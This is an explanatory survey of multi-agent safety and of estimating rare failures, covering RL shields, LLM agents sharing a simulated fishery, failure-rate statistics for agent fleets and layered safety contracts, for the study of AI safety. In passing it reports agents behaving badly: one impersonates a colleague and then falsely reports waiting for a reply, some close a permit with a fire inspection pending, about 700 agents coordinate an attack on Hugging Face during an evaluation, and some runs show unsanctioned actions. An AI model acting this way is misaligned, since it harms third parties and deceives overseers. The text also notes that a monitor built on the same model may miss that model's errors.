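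Another option is to decide in advance which acceptable agents to leave alone. The owner of the building could allow recklessness on the left and forbid it on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow anything more without breaking the limit. They build shields that gradually approach saturation, using either records of past behavior or new experience gathered while the agent runs. In their experiments, these shields stayed within the limit and allowed much more than pessimistic ones. However, the shield may need a very large collection of past situations.

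All of these shields protect a single agent in an environment whose probabilities the designer knows. The model can include other agents only as part of that environment, with fixed probabilities for everything they do. The limit of 105 passes is right if the other robot swerves in 0.1% of meetings, but the shield cannot detect a change in that rate.

### Learning next to an agent that may turn hostile

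An agent can also learn to be safe while it learns its task. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) describe the usual setup for several agents in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All agents cooperate to keep an expected safety cost below a threshold, and the upper limit on the extra cost from compromised agents grows with the square of their number. Keeping the expected cost below a threshold is a weaker requirement than never leaving the safe states, because a policy can meet it and still cause an occasional accident.

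Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, drop the assumption that the other agent cooperates. Their example is a self-driving car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may block it or speed up. Over a series of fixed-length episodes, their algorithm learns how the environment reacts. Before each episode, it chooses a policy for the agent using optimistic predictions that the data still allow, then a damaging policy for the adversary using pessimistic predictions. The system returns to its starting state after each episode.

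Ganguly and colleagues measure how far each episode falls short of the safety threshold and add up the shortfalls, without letting good episodes cancel bad ones. They prove that, with high probability, this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall goes to zero.

The total shortfall may still grow without limit. If it grew like the square root of the number of episodes, for example, a million episodes would have an average shortfall of 0.001 but a total of 1,000. A result about the average is useful when failures are recoverable, as they all are here because of the reset after every episode, but it gives little information about how long it takes for a first accident to happen.

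The guarantee also covers only the total shortfall against adversary policies that the algorithm itself chose using its model. A real driver might find a more damaging response while that model is still inaccurate.

### Exploration as a source of deviations

Learning by trial and error conflicts with safety in a more basic way. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from experience. The classical proof that its estimates become correct assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Extensions to several learning agents often make the same assumption about every joint action. The agents can't meet this condition if a joint action that destroys them always remains available, because they can take it only once and learn nothing more afterward.

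Suppose two robots approach a crossing in every round. Each normally brakes but sometimes experiments, independently of the other, by driving on. If only one drives on, the other's braking prevents an accident, but if both drive on, the crash destroys them.

| Chance that each robot experiments in round t | Chance that both do | Fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | Certain, after 10,000 rounds on average |
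| 0.1/√t | 0.01/t | Certain, but the chance reaches one half only after 7 × 10²⁹ rounds |
| 0.1/t | 0.01/t² | 1.6% chance of ever happening |

In the last row, the sum of 0.1/t has no limit, so each robot can try both of its own actions infinitely often and still have a 98.4% chance of never crashing. But the robots would try the fatal combination only finitely often even if they could survive it, so they do not meet the condition that every joint action be tried infinitely often. The conflict between safety and exploration is therefore greatest for methods that require agents to learn the value of every combination.

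*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen et al., 2020) proves a related result about a single agent. An asymptotically optimal agent starts out not knowing how its environment works, but eventually acts as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. It has to keep trying everything, because an action that has always been harmful might bring the greatest possible reward next time.

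Cohen and colleagues conclude that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, an outcome they call incapacitation. The theorem relies on their No Heaven Assumption, because an agent that could count on near-maximal rewards forever would have no reason to keep exploring. They add that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

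Incapacitation need not be bad. A robot may be unable to destroy itself because its battery is flat or merely because a wall runs down the middle of its corridor. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for being unable to destroy itself. The theorem does not determine whether destruction or incapacitation is more likely. But in an environment with many ways to cause irreversible damage, an agent that keeps trying everything seems more likely to find one of them than to lose access to them all unharmed.

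Most practical systems are not asymptotically optimal, and designers can give up that goal. An agent that stops exploring may miss a better way to act, but it can avoid fatal actions. Designers then need to work out how it can still learn something useful.

The agent could try only actions that it already knows will not cause lasting harm. For example, a robot that does not know how long to wait at the crossing could try different waiting times, but never drive on without braking. Its safety then depends on how well it knows what is harmful. If each experiment it considers safe has an independent 0.1% chance of causing lasting harm, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 experiments without any. To have a chance of experimenting safely forever, it would need to reduce the risk of each new experiment quickly enough that the risks add up to a finite total.

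Cohen and colleagues favor having a mentor who already knows the environment guide the agent's exploration, so the agent doesn't have to discover fatal actions by trying them. But the mentor must already be safe, and the agent inherits the mentor's mistakes. Suppose one piece of advice in 10,000 is fatal. An agent that asks for advice 100 times and then relies on what it has learned faces about a 1% risk from the mentor, while one that keeps asking at the same rate will almost surely receive fatal advice eventually.

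Neither approach protects an agent from the experiments of others, which it faces as deviations. Suppose one robot's shield allows 105 passes because it is set for a deviation rate of 0.1%. If the other robot starts to try swerving in 1% of meetings, the risk of a collision over those 105 passes rises from 10% to 65%. The designer would have to restrict exploration by both robots, or give each a way to stop when the other begins to experiment.

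## Language models sharing a fishery

The two robots at the crossing have no time to react once both have driven on. Agents that share a lake usually deplete its fish over several rounds, so they may still be able to save the stock after one of them takes too many. Whether they do depends on how they respond.

Researchers have studied this with language models in GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, then the agents see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. GovSim also has versions with the same mathematics about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

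### One large catch

A full lake supports a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, because the other 50 tons double back to 100. Suppose one agent takes 30 tons once while the others take 10. Together they catch 70 tons, so 30 remain and the lake starts the next month with 60. The group could then respond in several ways:

- If all five go back to taking 10 tons, only 10 tons remain. The stock returns at 20, and the next harvest empties the lake.
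- If they take half of whatever is there, or 6 tons each, 30 tons remain and the stock holds at 60.
- If they take 2 tons each, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again a month later.

The same deviation leads to an absorbing failure in the first case and a full recovery in the last. To recover, each agent gives up 8 tons of its usual catch once. Holding the stock at 60 reduces each agent's catch by 4 tons every month, so by the third month each agent has lost more than it would have by recovering.

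With a fixed catch of 10 tons each, even a tiny excess in one month eventually wipes out the stock. If the stock is S, next month's stock is 2(S − 50), so the gap between the stock and 100 tons doubles every month. One extra ton caught in month 1 reduces the stock to 98 tons, then 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and the harvest in month 7 empties the lake.

A lower quota leaves a margin for overfishing. If the group otherwise takes Q tons in total each time, a full lake can survive a single excess catch of up to 100 − 2Q tons. With a quota of 8 tons each, Q is 40, so one agent can exceed its quota by 20 tons once. The stock then regrows to 80 tons and stays there.

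### The first results

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all since superseded, with five runs in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. None of the other models in the main results lasted 12 months, and most usually exhausted the resource at the first harvest. That harvest comes before any discussion, so these groups failed before they could make an agreement.

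The models had trouble partly because they were bad at the arithmetic. When they had to choose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Without discussion, the more successful models overused the resource by 22% more than with it. A prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same, added four months to the average survival time. But this prompt also told the models that the stock would shrink if every agent caught more than a stated amount, so the improvement may come as much from being given that amount as from moral reasoning.

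Piatti and colleagues also tested what happens when a deviator joins. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximize its own profit and no knowledge of the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3% (5 of 15), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others objected.

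### One overfisher among four

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiments with three runs per model. The fishery lasted 12 months in every run with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3, but collapsed within about two months with the other models. When given the universalization prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models also sustained the fishery for 12 months in every run.

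The mixed groups are more informative about deviations. When all five agents were GPT-4o-mini, each took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. Curvo and colleagues then grouped one GPT-4o-mini agent with four agents from a more successful model. The group survived every run with four DeepSeek-V3 agents but none with four GPT-4-turbo agents, where the stock lasted 3.7 months on average.

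The groups may have collapsed because a catch that is sustainable in a full lake is too large once the stock has dropped. If one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10, the stock recovers only to 80 tons. If every agent then takes 10 tons per round, the stock falls to 60 tons, then to 20, and the fourth harvest empties the lake. The GPT-4-turbo groups collapsed at about that time. Curvo and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch after the others objected. In one conversation they quote, however, the agents proposed returning to 10 tons each right after one of them had taken 20. If the others had taken 10 tons, the sustainable limit by then was 8 tons each.

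Two GPT-4o-mini agents in a group with three DeepSeek-V3 agents would reduce the stock to 60, as in the worked example. Of the three runs with this mix, one lasted 12 months and the others collapsed after three and four months.

### Groups that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents pass binding laws, because they can ignore what they agreed in a discussion. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, which may cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. If the program passes an automatic check and a majority votes for it, it stays in force in later rounds.

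In this version, each agent also needs 7 tons a month and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. This makes recovery harder. If five agents take only what they need from a stock of 60 tons, they leave 25, which grows back to only 50. To rebuild the stock, they must catch less than they need and cover the rest from savings.

Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Groups that expelled a member could still count as successes.

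| Capacity of the lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declines to 65 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Declines to 56 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row has a p-value of 0.035, or 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Under scarcity, laws made no significant difference.

A lake with a capacity of 56 tons yields 28 tons a month, enough for exactly four agents. The agents understood that expulsion was the remedy and often proposed it. Across all three settings, 16.9% of proposals were expulsions whose preview named the member to be expelled, but only 1.6% of these passed. In a separate experiment, Rehm had models vote on variations of a single law. They approved an expulsion 8.3% of the time when the preview named the member and 54.7% when the expulsion would take effect only in a later round.

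Other changes helped more than the power to make laws. Giving the group a reserve of 100 tons raised its success rate in the harshest setting from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did letting the models reason at length. Acting early may also matter. All seven groups that expelled a member within the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six that waited until round six or later. But Rehm notes that groups that legislate early may have been healthier to begin with.

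### Coordinating without discussion

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed communication and compared seven ways of prompting agents to reason. They ran 50 games per scenario with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. Their survival score appears to be the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, since one method scored exactly 8.3%, or one round in 12, throughout a scenario.

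Agents that simply reasoned about the situation and acted scored 26.5%. Asking them to predict one another's choices raised the score only to 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their own method asks each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and then to take the part that goes with its label, such as A0 or A4. This method scored 85.2% overall and 99% in the fishery.

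This works because copies of one model tend to arrive at the same division. They can also all misread the situation in the same way, leaving no agent to compensate for the others. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in which agents consider whether the resource is already divided, the agents shared out the whole stock instead of the sustainable harvest, and the score fell to 58.1%.

### A target with no margin

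The fishery experiments don't show clearly whether models adapt to their partners or follow a fixed habit that happens to suit the lake. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, distinguished between these possibilities with a collective-risk dilemma, a game researchers devised to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

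If the players split the target equally, each pays 2 units per round and ends with 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best to pay nothing when p is below one half and to meet the target exactly when p is above it. At p = 0.1, for example, paying nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average.

In 3,950 games with five models, the size of the risk hardly affected how much the models paid. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 paid about an equal share whenever there was any risk, and Grok 4.20 paid far more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. When asked which strategy earned more, three of the models mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk even though their payments did not.

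The models responded to their partners, though rarely in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who either always paid nothing, which put the target out of reach, or always paid 4, which made the model's help unnecessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite largely stopped paying once the history showed that the outcome was settled. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid another 8 to 16 units per game after that point. Because the prompt did not show the running total, some of this waste may come from addition errors.

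Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met the target every time, almost always by contributing exactly 120 units. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six players, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool 2 units short when it was too late for anyone to make up the difference. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contribute slightly more than they need to, could still meet the target after the same lapse. As with the 10-ton catch, a group that aims for the exact limit has no margin for even one small deviation.

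Replacing agents that earn less can make such failures more common, because whoever pays least in a group keeps the most. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied higher earners, Qwen3-235B came to dominate. Groups then met the target in 47% of games at p = 0.9, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed across groups, copying instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

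### What twelve rounds can show

Suppose each of five agents independently has a 1% chance each month of taking 30 tons, or whatever is left if there is less. The rest of the time, all of them follow one of the three responses from the worked example. The table gives approximate results for a lake that starts full.

| The group's rule | Collapse within 12 months | Within 1,000 months | Mean time to collapse |
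|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 tons each | 40% | over 99.99% | 22 months |
| Take half the stock | 2% | over 99.99% | 60 months |
| Take only what exceeds 50 tons | 0.1% | 10% | 9,000 months |

Taking half the stock prevents one deviation from causing a collapse, but it never lets the stock recover. Each deviation lowers the stock further, and the third usually empties the lake, however many months apart they come. If a group rebuilds the stock, the fishery collapses only when several deviations fall close together. That group's fishery will still collapse eventually, because the deviation rate is constant.

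In 50 games of 12 months each, a researcher would expect about one collapse under the second rule and none under the third. The researcher could hardly distinguish the two groups from these results, even though one lasts 150 times as long as the other.

Extrapolating from a survival rate is also risky. If GPT-4o's 53.3% survival rate reflected a constant monthly risk of collapse, that risk would be about 5%, and the chance of lasting 100 months would be about 0.5%. But the figure pools three scenarios, and GPT-4o survived all of Curvo and colleagues' runs in the fishery. An average over differing groups is not the monthly risk that any one group faces. Piatti and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. This makes runs easier to repeat but suppresses the occasional odd choices that matter most over thousands of rounds.

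Short runs are better suited to measuring how a group responds to overfishing. A researcher can make one agent overfish in month 4 and see whether the stock has recovered by month 8, then repeat this with larger catches and several overfishers. The results, combined with a separate estimate of the deviation rate, would allow a calculation like the one in the table. That calculation would assume that the group responds in month 1,000 as it did in month 5. One reason to doubt this is that some models in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperated less as their visible history grew.

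### When the wording changes the result

The same group may also behave differently if someone rewrites its instructions. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where agents had to remove trash, but kept the mathematics the same. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month, kept the house livable for all 12 months in every run.

A sentence about how agents regard one another can also affect their behavior. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements about attitudes, trust or influence to the prompts of four models playing GovSim, with five runs per condition. In groups of three, positive relations led to clearly better management of the fishery than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Stating that all relations were neutral produced worse results than saying nothing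 in 11 of 12. In Rehm's voting experiment, under the harshest scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own expulsion after a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after one about self-interest.

Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can also affect cooperation. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and described the same strategic, payoff-maximizing character either in a plain paragraph or in a bulleted list. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

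Tests of one agent at a time can miss much of this effect. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 points when two copies played each other. Interaction also strengthened the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but weakened it for DeepSeek-V3.2. A designer therefore can't assume that a group will magnify or cancel its members' sensitivity.

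Ye and colleagues did not test the fishery, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Their earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), argues that a claim based on such a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind it, and that claims meant to guide policy need the most checking. An estimated probability of collapse needs a lot of checking, because a small change in the deviation rate or in the group's response can change the expected time to collapse by a large factor.

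More runs with the same prompt would reduce the statistical error but would not reveal this problem. A better estimate would use several prompts with the same meaning and report a separate result for each. Suppose a group empties the lake within months under one prompt format in ten, but takes 9,000 months under the other nine. An operator who picks a format at random then has about a 10% chance of an early collapse, and a researcher who tested only one of the nine good formats would not detect this risk.

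## Fleets of AI agents and the estimation of rare failures

The calculations so far began with a known deviation rate or a known hazard. A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI agent must instead use its record of past runs to estimate how often future runs will end in a safety violation, where a run is one task from start to finish. If violations are rare, the record may not contain any.

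### What a clean record can show

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n clean runs can rule out any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −pn, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent runs without a failure, and statisticians call it the rule of three. After 10,000 such runs the bound is 0.03%, so the expected number of failures in the next million runs could still be as high as 300.

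The rule also gives the amount of testing needed to support a promise. For the robots in the corridor, a 1% chance of collision over 10,000 rounds meant a hazard of about one in a million per round. To support that figure with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about three million rounds without a collision. That is 300 times the period the promise covers, and the ratio is the same for any horizon at this risk and confidence level.

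A record with one failure in n runs is still useful, since it gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n on the failure rate. Repeating a test until it has no failures is a bigger problem. If the true failure rate is 0.03%, a test of 10,000 runs has no failures only 5% of the time. But a developer who makes a cosmetic change after each failed test and tries again has a 40% chance of getting a clean test within ten attempts. The rule of three can't be applied to that test alone, because the failures in the earlier attempts also count.

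### When the rate is unknown

An operator may want the probability that the next T runs will be clean, not just an upper bound on p. Calculating it requires a prior, which is a set of beliefs about p before any testing. Under a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the chance of n clean runs is the average of (1 − p)^n over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). After n clean runs, the chance of T more is therefore

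(n + 1)/(n + T + 1).

After 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean is 91%. The chance falls to 50% for the next 10,000 and 1% for the next million.

Under this prior, the hazard in the next run after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2). Like the hazard 0.01/t in the corridor, this hazard has an infinite sum, so a failure is certain eventually but the mean wait is infinite. The hazard falls with each clean run because a longer clean record makes high failure rates less plausible, not because the agent has improved.

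Other priors give different numbers, but the same rule determines the long-run survival probability under every prior. As T grows, (1 − p)^T goes to zero for every positive p and stays at one only if p is zero. The probability of surviving forever is therefore the probability that the operator assigns to a failure rate of exactly zero. Under the uniform prior, that probability is zero.

Suppose an operator starts 10% confident that the failure rate is exactly zero. If the remaining 90% is spread evenly over all other rates, 10,000 clean runs raise that confidence to 99.9%. If the operator instead thinks the only alternative is a rate of one in a million, the same record raises it to only 10.1%, because a system with that rate would also complete all 10,000 runs without failure 99% of the time. Testing alone therefore can't justify a belief in zero risk, and the operator needs a separate reason,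 such as a shield that makes the harmful action impossible.

### Long tasks and constant hazards

Developers often test agents on short tasks and deploy them on longer ones. The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that every step has the same chance of success, s, so a task of N steps succeeds with probability s^N. This is the survival formula with steps in place of rounds.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and had each model attempt each task three times under each of two setups, for 23,392 completed runs. In the standard setup, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones.

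Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard would imply, but their figures give only limited support for this. In one calculation they treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as equivalent to four short ones, so a model that succeeds on short tasks with probability p should succeed on these with probability p⁴. Eight of the ten models did better than that. Human working time is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The average score for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

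Averaging over easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard seem to fall. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 75%, so attempts at two tasks chosen independently should both succeed 56% of the time. If both attempts are at the same task, they should both succeed 62.5% of the time. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed on only 2% of tasks.

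*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) counted steps directly. It covers 10,664 runs of nine older models on four kinds of artificial task, with a program checking every answer. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to discover the next. The table shows the success rates of four models on this task.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
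| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If the hazard were constant, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success rate at eight steps would imply 76% at sixteen, far above the actual 13%. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts each. If so, the perfect scores at four steps are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

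Across all four kinds of task, a constant hazard fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so a constant hazard is only an approximation even where it fits best. The paper's projections are harder to accept. From an average success rate of 61% per step, it projects 42% success for tasks of eight steps and 24% for tasks of a hundred, whereas a constant rate of 61% gives 2% for eight steps and practically zero for a hundred. The projected decline is too slow for any single rate, though it could come from averaging over models and tasks with very different rates.

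An agent's own confidence at each step is not enough to estimate how often it fails over a whole run. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure at each of ten steps, and each step is correct in 90% of runs. If its errors are independent, it completes all ten steps correctly in 35% of runs. If the errors always fall in the same runs, the figure is 90%, and if no two errors fall in the same run, it is zero. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that errors were not independent in real runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in late steps.

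### Recovery after an error

Errors within a run tend to be linked because an agent keeps relying on its earlier mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

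Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the original error. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and no response fully removed the error.

A language model, Claude, made these judgments, and no human checked a sample for agreement. The collection contains only failures, so it excludes runs in which agents noticed an error, fixed it and completed the task. The results therefore show how recovery fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

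To show why recovery matters, Wang and colleagues use a model with three states. A clean run picks up an error with probability q at each step. A run with an error returns to clean with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise continues with the error. The mean number of steps before failure is

1/q + 1/b + r/(qb).

The table uses their illustrative values, q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

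| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Mean steps to failure | Chance of surviving 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 87 | 31% | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 220 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 387 | 77% | 7% |

Failure is certain in every row, but recovery largely determines how long it takes. At r = 0.25, the term containing r accounts for 167 of the 220 steps.

Short tests hardly reveal this difference. Over ten steps, the agent that never recovers fails in 5.5% of runs, and the agent with r = 0.25 fails in 3.2%. Extrapolating from 5.5% at a constant hazard would give the agent that never recovers a 57% chance of surviving 100 steps, but its true chance is 11%. The hazard starts at zero, because a run must contain an error before it can fail, and then rises as more of the surviving runs carry errors.

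A tester can learn more by planting errors and measuring how often the agent recovers, but the errors must resemble real ones. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged a faulty tool in 91% of trials when it returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

### Failed tasks and safety violations

These studies mostly measure whether agents complete their tasks, not whether they act safely. An agent that gives up halfway may do no harm, and one that finishes may have deleted someone else's files along the way. The hazard of task failure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the hazard of a safety violation. In 92 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system.

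Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, measured unsafe behavior directly. They put 12 agents through 1,072 simulated scenarios, each under two sets of instructions. In one, an agent handling building permits saw that a fire-safety inspection was pending but closed the permit after a user pressed it to hurry. On average, a language-model judge rated 47.1% of episodes unsafe. The rate was lower for most types of risk when the instructions warned agents about the limits of their authority.

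This is a stress test, since every scenario contained a trap and another language model played a user who pushed the agent toward it. To estimate how often agents would behave unsafely in deployment, an operator would also need to know how often real tasks contain such traps. If one task in 10,000 does, and agents react as they did in the test, about 0.005% of tasks end in unsafe behavior. If one in 100 does, about 0.5% do. An operator can repeat the test to measure more precisely how agents respond to traps, but needs records of real use to estimate how often traps occur.

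### What the incidents of 2026 say about independence

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. The agents coordinated on their message board, so their failures were not independent.

The share of agents that attacked, 700 of 1,200 or 58%, measures the size of one event, not the failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 1,000 such evaluations with 1,200 agents each, and that 700 agents attack in one evaluation and none attack in the others. The average rate is then about 0.06% per agent. If agents attacked independently at that rate, about half of the evaluations would contain at least one attacker, and hardly any would contain more than four.

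Testing can easily miss linked failures of this kind. In the same example, a tester who samples 100 evaluations has a 90% chance of seeing no attack. If the tester then counts the 120,000 clean agent runs as separate trials and applies the rule of three, the upper bound is 0.0025% per agent, less than a twentieth of the true average. The correct count is 100 clean evaluations, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of evaluations with an attack.

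The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate under the same test conditions is about 4% to 15%. More runs would narrow this interval but would not show the rate in deployment, because the result depends on the tasks, tools and safeguards in the test. An unsanctioned action also may not cause a safety violation.

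We can't estimate the failure rate in deployment from the attack on Hugging Face either. We know about the attack because it happened, and the ratio of 700 to 1,200 leaves out every comparable evaluation in which nothing went wrong.

### Contracts that state probabilities

Engineers often guarantee how one component will behave, provided the other components work as specified. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts of this kind for AI agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Each contract specifies what a layer of protection assumes, what it guarantees, and how likely the guarantee is to hold.

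Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms and bring water to anyone who needs it. Before the robot sets off, a user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's wishes and the house rules, and rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest periods. An operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the certified range, and closes off a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

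A run is safe if all three guarantees hold. If they hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance of a safe run is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If a run is safe when all three layers work, and each works in 99.9% of runs, then at least 99.7% of runs are safe. This bound comes from adding the failure probabilities, so it holds even if failures are correlated across layers. Risks can be added across runs in the same way, so to keep the total risk over 10,000 runs below 1%, each layer's failure rate must be below about one in three million runs. By the rule of three, showing this for one layer with 95% confidence takes about nine million independent runs without a failure.

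Bensalem and colleagues recognize that one language model may serve several layers, so a single flaw makes them fail together. They argue that their bounds are still valid in this case but overly cautious. The table tests this claim for three layers that each fail in 0.1% of runs.

| How the layers fail | Risk if any one failure does harm | Risk if only a triple failure does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2997% | One in a billion |
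| Always together | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Their claim is correct for the simple bound above, which concerns the middle column, but it would be badly wrong for a designer who relies on one layer to catch what another misses. A common cause then makes the risk a million times greater than the figure calculated by assuming independence.

A refined version of the bound is invalid even in the middle column. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, to account for overlapping failures. When all three layers always fail together, this adds 0.1% three times to the original 99.7%, so the supposed lower bound on safety becomes 100%, above the true figure of 99.9%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which here is exactly 99.9%.

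Backup layers are appealing partly because they can reduce the number of trials needed to bound a rare risk, but this works only if a monitor catches an agent's real errors as reliably as the ones testers plant. Suppose the agent makes no dangerous error in 3,000 runs, and the monitor catches all of another 3,000 planted errors. The rule of three bounds each failure rate at 0.1%. Multiplying these bounds gives a risk of at most one in a million after 6,000 trials instead of three million, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, however, the multiplication may be invalid, because the monitor may miss exactly the errors that the agent makes.

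### After an update

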